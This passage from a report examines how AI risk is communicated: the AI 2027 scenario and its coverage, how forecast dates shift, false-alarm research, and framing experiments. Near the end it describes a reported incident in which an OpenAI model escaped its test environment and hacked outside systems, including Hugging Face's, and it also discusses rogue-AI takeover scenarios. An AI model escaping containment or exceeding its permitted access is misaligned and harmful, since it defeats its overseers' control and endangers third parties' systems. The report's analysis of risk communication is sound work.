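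*AI 2027* has two endings, a race and a slowdown. Its authors wrote the race ending first and considered it more likely. According to Lifland, they added the slowdown ending partly to work out what success would require and partly because a single ending might have made them look too confident. But presenting two endings side by side can lead readers to think they are equally likely. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Max Harms praises the scenario but considers only the race ending realistic. He thinks people should understand that the slowdown ending is "an exercise in hope".

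The endings also share nearly all their assumptions up to late 2027, so they show little of the uncertainty about how fast AI will develop. By contrast, the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* has five scenarios that vary in how quickly AI improves and how concentrated its development is. Each scenario has two endings and a section on its assumptions. This format makes it harder to mistake one story for the forecast, but it probably also makes each story harder to remember.

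### From scenario to prediction

Much of the coverage presented one ending of *AI 2027* as a prediction. The headline of Cityview's *We will all be dead by 2030* (2025) attributes that claim to a "credentialed forecast". The description of BBC World Service's *AI2027* (2025), a video with AI-generated scenes from the story, calls *AI 2027* a research paper "predicting that artificial intelligence will go rogue in 2027" and cause human extinction within a decade.

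In *Will AI Destroy Humanity In The Next Ten Years?*, an article about the BBC video, Kanchwala (2025) promises footage of "exactly how it will happen" and gives 2037 as the date of extinction. In the race ending, people die in 2030, so Kanchwala seems to have added the BBC's ten years to 2027.

Other writers were more careful. The Week's *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?* reports the prediction that superintelligence "could emerge by 2027". The blog post *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026) uses both "explores" and "predicts", but puts "predicts" in quotation marks.

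Journalists had some reason to read *AI 2027* as a prediction. Its first sentence begins "We predict", though the prediction is only that superhuman AI will have an enormous impact over the next decade. It also has a year in its title and numerical forecasts beside the text. In its review, Inference Magazine recommends reading it both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction. In this report's terms, it is a scenario that contains some forecasts, and the coverage wrongly treated the scenario's ending as one of them.

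The authors noticed some of this, and in November 2025 they added a note to the top of the website saying that they didn't know when AI would reach human level. When a commenter on the AI Futures Project blog accused Kokotajlo of telling everyone that there were only a year or two left, he replied that they had always given probability distributions with medians later than 2027. The commenter answered that many people had taken 2027 as a confident date anyway. Kokotajlo's dates have since moved both later and earlier, but readers are still likely to remember the year in the title.

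### Does the detail inform or mislead?

In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus says he thinks the detail in *AI 2027* misleads. He calls it a work of fiction that looks like science and compares its effect on readers to the Linda problem. He admires its authors' skill at "rendering things vivid" and shares their aim of getting people to prepare for powerful AI. But he argues that the thriller-like writing hides how many separate things must happen as described, and on time, for the scenario to come true.

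To show this, Marcus supposes that the dark ending needs eight independent events, each with a 5% chance. Multiplying these gives about 1 in 26 billion. He concludes that the chance of the story coming true within a decade is "indistinguishable from zero".

Marcus is right that a long chain of steps is less likely than it feels, but his answer depends almost entirely on the 5%, which he presents as a generous guess. The chance of completing eight steps is 0.4% if each has a 50% chance, and 17% if each has an 80% chance. The steps also aren't independent. An AI that can do the work of the best programmers makes automated AI research much more likely, so each probability should be conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

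The record so far also suggests that 5% was too low, at least for the early steps. Marcus doubted that AI agents would be much help with AI research by the end of 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that most of their qualitative predictions for that year were on pace, while quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed. In July 2026 they raised that figure to about 75%. They were grading their own work, and they had always considered the years up to 2026 easier to predict. Still, if each step had had only a 1-in-20 chance, the story would probably have differed greatly from actual events by now.

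Even a correct probability for this story wouldn't cover the other ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Marcus himself points out that people could misuse advanced AI even if it never goes rogue, and he wouldn't rule out human-level AI within ten years. But a reader who remembers only "indistinguishable from zero" could easily apply that estimate to AI catastrophe in general.

Lifland and his colleagues defend detail mainly as a way of finding mistakes. Vague statements are more likely to be true, as Lifland says, but harder to check. They tried for some time to write a good ending that didn't rely on solving the alignment problem within two or three months, but they couldn't make the politics believable. They might not have noticed this problem if they had only written that governments "should slow down". Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote their story in a more engaging style, hoped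 that it would be "concrete and detailed enough" for people to disagree and write their own versions. Lunt quotes this in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, then disagrees with the story and presents a different version.

These benefits go mostly to people who write scenarios or argue with them, and Lifland was disappointed by how few good alternative scenarios other people wrote. Someone who reads *AI 2027* once, or watches a video about it, is less likely to check the assumptions and more likely to remember the bioweapon. The authors also wanted a wide audience, and they chose a story partly because, Lifland said, the subject "feels more pressing or real" that way. That may be a good reason to write a story, but the experiments on imagination suggest that events that feel more real will often seem more likely too.

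Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. The academics felt that the dominant stories about AI swing between threat and miracle cure and distract the public from what the technology can do. These are informed opinions rather than measurements of what readers believe, and they date from 2020, when AI could do far less than it can now.

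Nobody seems to have run an experiment on readers of *AI 2027*. Lifland's impression is that many people moved in the right direction, towards thinking that very powerful AI could arrive soon, while some fixated on the exact year. He hears mostly from people who cared enough to respond, so his impression is weak evidence about everyone else.

The closest study is probably the Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares, though its audience heard a talk instead of reading a story. As noted earlier, 60% of people with little prior familiarity raised their estimates, compared with none of the self-described experts. Ashkinaze and colleagues also found the largest effects among people who knew little about the topic. In the science experiment, personalised stories raised support for funding in this group by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert-written story, but had almost no effect on everyone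 else. A scenario that reaches beyond AI specialists, as *AI 2027* did, may therefore affect most of its readers more than it affects the people who reviewed its drafts.

Researchers could test whether *AI 2027* misleads readers by randomly assigning people to read the race ending, a plain summary with the authors' probabilities, or both. They would then ask participants how likely the authors thought extinction was and how likely they themselves think it is. If people who read only the race ending gave much higher answers to the first question than people who read only the summary, the story form would be at fault. The group that read both would show whether adding probabilities corrects the error.

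### The worst case that became "business as usual"

Climate scientists have already seen people treat a scenario as a prediction. RCP8.5 is one of four pathways that researchers developed around 2010 so that different climate models could use the same assumptions about greenhouse gases. It has the highest emissions of the four and leads to warming of nearly 5°C by 2100. The researchers did not assign a probability to any of the pathways.

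RCP8.5 assumes no climate policy, so it was natural to see it as what would happen if the world did nothing new, and many scientists, officials and journalists called it "business as usual". Hausfather and Peters objected to this in *Emissions – the "business as usual" story is misleading* (2020). They pointed out that RCP8.5 requires coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century, which had become very unlikely as clean energy got cheaper, and that existing policies put the world on course for about 3°C of warming. They wanted researchers to present RCP8.5 as an unlikely worst case and to say how likely different scenarios are. They also worried that exaggerating the danger could make the problem seem unsolvable.

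Some researchers disagreed that RCP8.5 had become unrealistic. In *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) found that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of the pathway, and argued that it was still useful for studying risks up to the middle of the century. Both sides could be right, because the pathways differ much less in their early decades than in their later ones. Similarly, AI progress in 2025 was fairly close to the *AI 2027* scenario, but this is weak evidence that the scenario's ending will come true.

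RCP8.5 is only a partial parallel to *AI 2027*. People mistook RCP8.5, the most extreme of four pathways, for the default. *AI 2027* did present its authors' best guess about the main events, but people mistook its most dramatic ending for a confident prediction. That mistake will also be harder to correct, because Hausfather and Peters could compare RCP8.5 with trends in coal use and existing policies, whereas nobody has comparable data on what misaligned superintelligent AIs would do.

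Kokotajlo and his colleagues labelled their next scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen et al., 2026), more clearly. In it, governments delay superintelligence until 2040. They subtitled it "Plan A" and announced it as "a recommendation, *not* a prediction". Readers who see only "AI 2040" could still take 2040 for a forecast, though *AI 2040* states that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the US and China.

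## Dates and missed deadlines

Some people hope that an early date, like the one in the title of *AI 2027*, will make the public take AI more seriously. Others fear that the public will stop listening if the year passes without the predicted events. Researchers have tested the first effect at least once with AI forecasts, but the evidence on the second comes from weather and disaster warnings.

### Do nearer dates cause more worry?

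UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a survey experiment that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran with 2,440 US adults in March 2024. Three randomly chosen groups read that, according to experts, advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers ranging from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The date given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group saw no date. Everyone then estimated when their own job and other people's would be automated, rated their worry about job loss, and said whether they supported various policies.

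The dates made little difference. People who read about AI's progress expected automation somewhat sooner, but the change was too small to matter much. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three dates, readers were modestly more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group. Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. Support for a universal basic income, limits on automation and job retraining hardly changed. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) states at one point that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but the paper's abstract, which it includes, reports that in general they did not.

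The most distant date, 2060, had the clearest effect, which is odd because a 50-year-old in 2024 would be 86 by then. Menon and Zhang suggest that readers may have found 2060 more credible, though the experiment did not test this. Their explanation is plausible because workers in March 2024 could see that AI was not about to replace most of their colleagues within two years.

The difference between the dates may also be due to chance. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a comparison between two of them would reliably detect only effects above roughly 0.16 standard deviations. Three equally small effects could easily produce one significant result and two non-significant ones, so a significant result for 2060 alone does not show that 2060 worried people more than 2026 did.

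The lack of any effect on policy is more convincing, because Zhang had found the same thing before. The Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) summarises three earlier experiments in which making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it.

AI has advanced a great deal since the 2024 survey. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made their coding about four times as fast, according to AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The project thinks they probably overestimated, and Kokotajlo puts the current speedup at about two times. Even so, people who have seen AI do this much work might find a date of 2030 far easier to believe than respondents did in 2024, though nobody seems to have repeated the experiment.

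### Why a near date might feel different

Menon and Zhang based their experiment on construal level theory, which Trope and Liberman set out in *Temporal Construal*. According to the theory, people think about distant events in terms of a few general features and near events in terms of practical details. For example, people think of a wedding a year away as a celebration of a couple's love, but the day before, they think about what to wear and how to get there. Similarly, job losses in 2060 might make people think about "the future of work", while job losses next year might make them think about how to pay the rent.

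In this theory, distance can also make a danger more worrying. Trope and Liberman argue that this happens when an event's general description is worse than its details. Their example is "cheating", which sounds worse than "peeking at my neighbor's exam to compare answers". Mass unemployment in 2060 might likewise sound worse than new invoicing software in 2026. They also argue that people can be at least as confident about distant events as about near ones, because people leave out the details that would make them doubt their predictions. That would fit Menon and Zhang's suggestion that 2060 was easier to believe.

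A theory that can explain either result is not much use for choosing a date, and its central claim has also replicated poorly. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) tested 2,941 people in a repeat of a well-known 1998 experiment on distance in time, as part of a project involving 78 laboratories. The experiment measured whether people described actions by their purpose or by the steps involved. The effect was 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original. The participants were mostly young, and the project did not test worry or behaviour, but the result gives little reason to expect a near date to make AI feel much more concrete.

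### Most likely year, median year and interval

A single year can mean several things. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster gives these probabilities for when AI will be able to do every job:

| Period | Chance that it arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 14% | 22% |
| 2029 | 12% | 34% |
| 2030 | 9% | 43% |
| 2031 | 7% | 50% |
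| 2032–2035 | 16% | 66% |
| 2036–2045 | 14% | 80% |
| 2046–2075 | 10% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2028. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, is the end of 2031. An 80% interval that leaves out 10% at each end runs from early 2028 to the end of 2075. A journalist could accurately put any of these in a headline, but a reader who sees "AI most likely to take every job in 2028" would probably not guess that the forecaster gives a 78% chance that this won't have happened by the end of that year.

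The mode comes before the median because the distribution is skewed. AI can't arrive before the present, but it could take many decades. AI Futures Project's own forecasts also have a long tail because it expects computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in later years. One of its forecasters gives a 60% chance of an "automated coder" by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. An automated coder is AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. This forecaster therefore thinks it will more likely than not arrive within about three and a half years, but leaves a 20% chance that it takes more than eight.

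Mean dates can be even more confusing. Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers when AI would have subjective experience. In one set of 248 answers, the median was about 2050 and the middle half ran from 2034 to 2060. A few very late answers pulled the mean to 2074, later than at least three-quarters of the answers.

The median of a skewed forecast also tends to move later as time passes. Suppose 2028 ends and AI still can't do every job. If the forecaster has learned nothing else, they must rescale the remaining 78% of the probability to 100%, which moves the median from the end of 2031 to about September 2034. The date has moved nearly three years later in two years, even though the forecaster always thought AI would probably take beyond 2028.

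### How the dates behind *AI 2027* changed

The year in *AI 2027* was the median forecast of its lead author, Kokotajlo, when work on the story began. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028. His co-author Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying.

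AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024, first draft begun | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
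| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The revisions after publication were small compared with the earlier ones. Lifland's median moved 29 years closer between 2021 and April 2025, then about four years further away. In 2018, Kokotajlo's median was around 2070, though that is a rough reconstruction from a forecast he made for an earlier date.

News outlets reported the change when the dates moved back. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027", and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* used similar dates. It told readers that 2027 had never been a certainty, but called it a "central estimate", which sounds more like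 a median than the most likely year.

AI Futures Project objected that several newspapers, including the Guardian, had compared its old most likely year with a different kind of number from a new model. Some had also attributed the model's default dates to Kokotajlo, though those dates were based on Lifland's assumptions. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about two and a half years later than his earlier median, but a reader who saw only "2027" and "2034" would think the delay was seven years. The project accepts some of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

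Within months the forecast dates moved earlier again, which anyone who read only the January headlines would have missed. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project's forecasts moved slightly earlier again in its next update.

That next update also clarified what the dates mean. The authors had not made clear whether their forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some had assumed that nothing would slow it. All their forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If governments do intervene, the date could pass without the forecast being wrong, but a headline is unlikely to include that condition.

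### Do missed dates destroy trust?

The usual argument is that people stop responding to warnings after too many false alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. This does happen to some people. In the town of Carnation, where a dam siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, a resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to see whether an alarm was real, even though she thought waiting was probably the wrong decision.

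Tornado warnings are a larger test case, since about three-quarters of those in the US are false alarms. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) surveyed people within a month of severe weather and found that those in counties with higher false-alarm rates were less likely to have protected themselves. It also cites work by Simmons and Sutter that linked high false-alarm rates to 29–40% more casualties.

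But the people in Trainor's survey had little idea how often their local warnings were wrong. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false. A rate that people had not noticed is unlikely to have made them complacent, so something else about those counties may explain the result.

In four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern US, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (*Cry Wolf Effect?*, 2019) found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action. Those who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act.

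Experiments avoid the problem of comparing different places, and they do find a cry-wolf effect. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes an experiment in which people used forecasts to decide whether to salt roads. When false alarms rose from 64% to 68% of recommendations to salt, people followed the advice less often, though the effect was only moderate.

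In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (2024), Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel had people in the UK decide how much to pay for protection from extreme weather over ten imaginary seasons. For some, nearly half of the first nine seasons brought a false alarm, compared with about one in seven for the control group. These people later paid less for protection when they received a warning. But they still paid more when the forecast gave a higher risk, and this effect was much larger than that of the false alarms.

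Stating a probability may also limit the damage from a false alarm. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, had students play 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss. Some saw the probability of the loss, while others saw only a recommendation to pay or take the risk. The cry-wolf effect was stronger with recommendations, which Bolton and Katok attribute to the false certainty that recommendations convey. A flat statement that "AGI will arrive in 2027" conveys the same false certainty. If AGI doesn't arrive that year, readers can't tell that the forecaster had always thought a miss was likely.

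These results are hard to apply to AI, because people learn within hours whether a tornado has come and get many chances to judge the warnings. A forecast of AGI may take years to fail, and people may still disagree about whether it has. The US weather service also counts a warning as false if the tornado comes outside the predicted period. By that standard, a forecast of AGI in 2027 would be a false alarm if AGI arrived in 2029, even though it would still have been useful to anyone who used the extra time to prepare.

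How readers react to a missed date may depend largely on why they think the forecaster was wrong. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described an event that did not happen as predicted, often implying that the warning had been reasonable. Another 35% described a warning that was never justified, and some of them spoke of being lied to. Readers could interpret a missed AI date either way, and headlines about "delaying" the end of humanity probably don't encourage them to see the original forecast as reasonable.

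Iben Browning's earthquake prediction is a closer parallel to a dated AI forecast. He gave a 50-50 chance of a major earthquake in the central US on 3 December 1990, based on the pull of the moon and the tides. No major earthquake occurred, but the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *December 3, 1990* credits him with making people in the region more aware of earthquakes and better prepared. This is one case with no comparison group, and it shows only that a failed date need not make people ignore the danger, not that they would trust Browning again.

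Choosing a later date to avoid embarrassment is also risky. Lim and colleagues cite research in which both missed tornadoes and false alarms lowered trust in the weather service. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* notes that failures to warn of the eruptions at Ontake in 2014 and Whakaari in 2019 brought lasting criticism. If AGI arrives well before the forecast date, people who relied on that date will have had less time to prepare, and they may be less forgiving than those who prepared too soon.

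## Which harm is named and in what terms

A forecaster who has chosen a probability and a date must still decide which of AI's possible harms to put first and what to call it. An article about the next ten years of AI could truthfully open with job losses, biased software, chatbots that harm children, or human extinction, and choosing among them is a form of emphasis framing.

### Do extinction headlines distract from present harms?

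Some critics of extinction warnings argue that these warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, and that this suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi call this the distraction hypothesis and tested it in 2024 in three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the US. Participants read five headlines, each with the opening text of its article, about AI's existential threats, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines matched in style across the three topics, and a control group saw none.

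The existential headlines had these effects:

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
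| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about existential threats made people think AI was more capable of causing them, at least on the five-point scale, where the effect was about 6% of the scale's length in the third experiment. On the ten-point scale, the effect was only about 3% and was no longer significant after adjustment, so even the clearest result depends partly on the response scale.

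If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, the effects in the last seven rows would be negative, but only one is. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats expected immediate harms to have less impact, with an adjusted p-value just over the usual threshold. But in the third experiment, which was larger and used the same question, the effect was small and in the opposite direction. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right.

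Their experiments tested only one kind of distraction, though. Every participant had to rate immediate harms, which would have reminded them of those harms even if the headlines had pushed them out of mind. Extinction warnings could also crowd out other subjects without making any reader less concerned about bias. An editor with room for one AI story has to choose between extinction and biased software, and a legislator has limited hours for hearings.

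People in the third experiment thought existential harms were less likely than immediate ones and that AI was less capable of causing them. But they rated the impact of the two kinds of harm similarly, which is odd if taken literally, since extinction would be worse than any amount of biased software. Perhaps people struggle to rate how bad an event would be without considering how plausible it is.

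### Articles about risks and benefits

Hou and colleagues cite an experiment by Palm and colleagues as evidence that texts about the risks of AI can shape how people see AI. In that experiment, about 3,000 US adults read a mock news article on AI's benefits, one on its risks, or only a short definition of AI. Both articles were about 400 words long and covered the same subjects, such as health care, jobs and education.

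On seven-point scales, the risk article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points and their support for developing it by 0.67. The benefit article raised them by 0.40 and 0.24. The risk article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the benefit article did not significantly reduce it.

The experiment may not show that bad news about AI has twice the effect of good news. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't apply this test to the control group, which had no article. This may be why the control group ended up with 1,330 people, compared with 829 and 877 in the other two. If impatient people tend to like AI, removing them would exaggerate the effect of the risk article and understate that of the benefit article. Comparing the two articles with each other avoids this problem, and the gap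 between them was large, at 1.2 points for expected effects.

Much shorter texts seem to have much less effect. In an experiment published in 2021, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, support for developing AI was 59% among people who read a one-sentence "social progress" frame and 55% among those who read a one-sentence "Pandora's box" frame. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference to support.

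Emphasis can also change opinion about a particular effect of AI. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, told 2,142 US adults about either the good or the bad effects of AI on the environment. The positive message made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies to help people adopt AI-enabled technology. The negative message had the opposite effects on support for regulation and subsidies. The results were similar whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist.

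The positive message, that AI could save energy, was probably new to many of these people, especially any who had heard only about data centres' electricity use. In AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025), a poll from the month before the paper came out, 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact, and people were nearly twice as likely to say AI would hurt the environment as help it.

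These changes in policy support contrast with the earlier results, in which dates hardly affected support for any policy. This may be because an article about a specific harm gives people a reason to support a specific policy, while a date only changes how near the harm seems.

A text may also raise existential fears while discussing another subject. In *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media*, 170 people read about either social media sites where AI agents talk to each other or human-centred uses of AI. Those who read about the AI-only sites saw AI as more of an existential threat, and most of the difference came from heavy users of AI. The result needs replicating because each group had only about 85 people, and only some of them were heavy users. There was also no group that read nothing, so the difference may be partly due to the other article reassuring its readers.

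### What people find compelling

Trippenbach and colleagues compared harms by asking which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three each about jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 US adults each answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time.

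Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst on average and ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, although they ranked fourth of six themes among 18- to 24-year-olds.

A simple way to score a message in this kind of test is to subtract the number of times people choose it as worst from the number of times they choose it as best, then divide by the number of times they see it. If people see a message 1,000 times and choose it as best 300 times and worst 200 times, it scores +0.10. Every question produces one best choice and one worst choice, so the scores balance out around zero. One theme must therefore come first and another last, whether all 18 messages are highly effective or none has any effect.

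Suppose 10% of readers would sign a petition after reading a message about jobs, and 8% would after reading one about extinction. If people sense this difference, they might choose the jobs message nearly every time, and the extinction message would look like a failure even though it is four-fifths as effective.

People may not know what would change their minds. In the AI Impacts polls described earlier, respondents found the control argument about music compelling, but it did little to raise their estimates of AI risk. The best-worst test did not measure people's beliefs before or after reading, so its results are compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines change what people believe.

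Three messages are also a small sample of what a writer could say about a theme. One of the mental-health messages described AI as a good therapist until it made the user doubt what was real. It did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. Three different messages about existential risk might have done better, or even worse.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the low score: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. The test measured only which messages people chose.

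They are also open about wanting to mobilise the public. They recommend starting with jobs and children because they hope that pressure over everyday harms will lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. That may be a sensible plan for a campaign, but a forecaster who believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe would mislead readers by leaving it out because readers find unemployment more compelling.

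### Two guides with opposite aims

Two organisations published advice in 2026 on how to talk about AI, and both recommend discussing harms that people already face. They disagree about what to do with fears of AI takeover.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that it isn't aware or conscious like humans. Some people in the institute's focus groups and interviews had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. The definition seemed to reassure them, and they began to talk about AI as a technology that humans can control. The institute considers this a success because it wants people to focus on bias and other social harms. It has since turned its advice into a guide for advocates and policy leaders, *Communicating the Social Implications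 of AI* (2026).

However, the reassurance is based on a bad inference, because an AI system that pursued a harmful goal competently enough could cause a catastrophe without being conscious, just as a virus can cause a pandemic. A writer could therefore make readers complacent by using this definition, even in a calm tone and without intending to take sides.

The evidence for the reassurance is also fairly thin. FrameWorks Institute held six focus groups with 36 people in total and interviewed 50 people in each of two rounds, without comparison groups. It also ran randomised survey experiments with 7,867 US adults, but these were mainly about bias and took place between July 2022 and March 2023, when few people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT for long.

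In those experiments, one message said that AI "echoes" society's biases. It raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 1.8% compared with a control group, which was not a significant increase. Another message said that AI echoes the interests of powerful people, and it raised agreement by 6.5%. The claim about powerful people seems to have mattered more than the metaphor, but that round tested 14 messages with perhaps 225 readers each, so the difference between these two could be due to chance.

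Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. It recommends a script that starts with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moves to an actual incident, and only then discusses catastrophe and regulation.

The first version, in July 2026, relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI. These warnings convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. For the August sessions, Engagious replaced them with the story of how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked systems outside it, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants hadn't heard about this, and many were horrified. Engagious says catastrophic risks no longer seemed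 like implausible fearmongering to them.

The report gives no sample sizes or scores, and the incident wasn't the only change between the rounds. The second script also acknowledged that AI risk can sound like science fiction and replaced "AI is making people dumber" with "AI is dehumanizing". So it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the incident, though an actual event would plausibly persuade people more than an executive's prediction.

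The incident is relevant evidence because it shows that an AI system can escape a test environment, but it does not show that such a system could take over or kill everyone. Readers may confuse the two claims, so a writer who uses the incident to support a forecast of extinction would need to explain what else would have to happen first.

FrameWorks wanted people to worry less about AI takeover, while Engagious wanted them to take catastrophic risks seriously. Each tested whether its messages moved people in the direction it wanted, and each found wording that seemed to help. Neither checked whether people ended up with an accurate idea of what experts believe.

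### Does it matter whether AI "thinks"?

Critics of human-like language argue that words such as "thinks" and "decides" make people overestimate AI and may add to people's fears about it. Hou and colleagues tested this with 815 US adults, 718 of whom read about either language models or recommendation systems, software that suggests products and videos. For example, half the texts about recommendation systems called them "smart engines", while the others called them "complex sets of algorithms" that companies use.

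The researchers reported Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 5 for "no effect" means the data are five times as likely if the text had no effect as if it had one. Someone who initially considered the two hypotheses equally likely would then put the chance of no effect at about 83%. Unlike an ordinary p-value, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that something makes no difference.

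The evidence favoured no difference on 12 of 13 outcomes when the researchers pooled both technologies, and on ten for recommendation systems alone. Those ten included loss of human control and how responsible developers are for harms. The edited text removed human-like verbs and also repeatedly named companies as the ones using the software, but readers still didn't assign developers noticeably more blame.

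The results for language models were less clear. The evidence favoured no difference on seven outcomes and was inconclusive on five. There was weak evidence of an effect on the remaining outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, but this could easily be a fluke among so many comparisons. All of these results come from a single reading session, so they don't rule out an effect from years of reading that AI "thinks".

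Another 97 people read the "Doomsday" packet, which contained excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms. Its results were:

| Outcome | Bayes factor | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect on society | 147,324 | A change (more negative) |
| Effectiveness of safety testing | 36.87 | A change (less confident) |
| Responsibility of the user for harms | 4.83 | No change |
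| Responsibility of the developer or deployer | 3.27 | No change |
| Replacement of human workers | 7.01 | No change |
| Loss of human control | Inconclusive | Neither |

The figure of 147,324 indicates overwhelming evidence that the average answer changed, but it doesn't measure how large the change was. It also can't show that the packet caused the change, because these readers had no control group. The evidence on safety testing has a further problem, because the questions before and after reading were different.

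Surprisingly, a packet about catastrophic AI had no clear effect on answers to questions about loss of control. Those questions changed between surveys, which could have hidden an effect, and 97 people may have been too few to detect a modest one.

Hou and colleagues conclude that people may be more sensitive to a text's content than to its language. Their results fit this conclusion but don't establish it, because the packet differed from the other texts in subject, stance, evidence and tone, and the researchers did not edit its wording. Comparing it with a packet that gave the same warnings in drier language would have shown whether the alarming words added to its effect.

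People also described a chatbot in more human terms after reading the packet. The paper calls this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor is only 2.671, and elsewhere the paper calls a factor of 2.893 weak. It is safer to treat this as a hint that frightening content might make people talk about AI as if it were a person, rather than the other way round.

### "Alongside pandemics and nuclear war"

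In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement signed by leading AI scientists and company heads. It said the world should make reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The comparison conveys how serious the signatories consider the risk without stating a probability.

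The research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample of 1,101 people to explain their answers and sorted the replies of the 342 who disagreed by reason. People could give more than one reason.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
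| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it, for example because it isn't sentient | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

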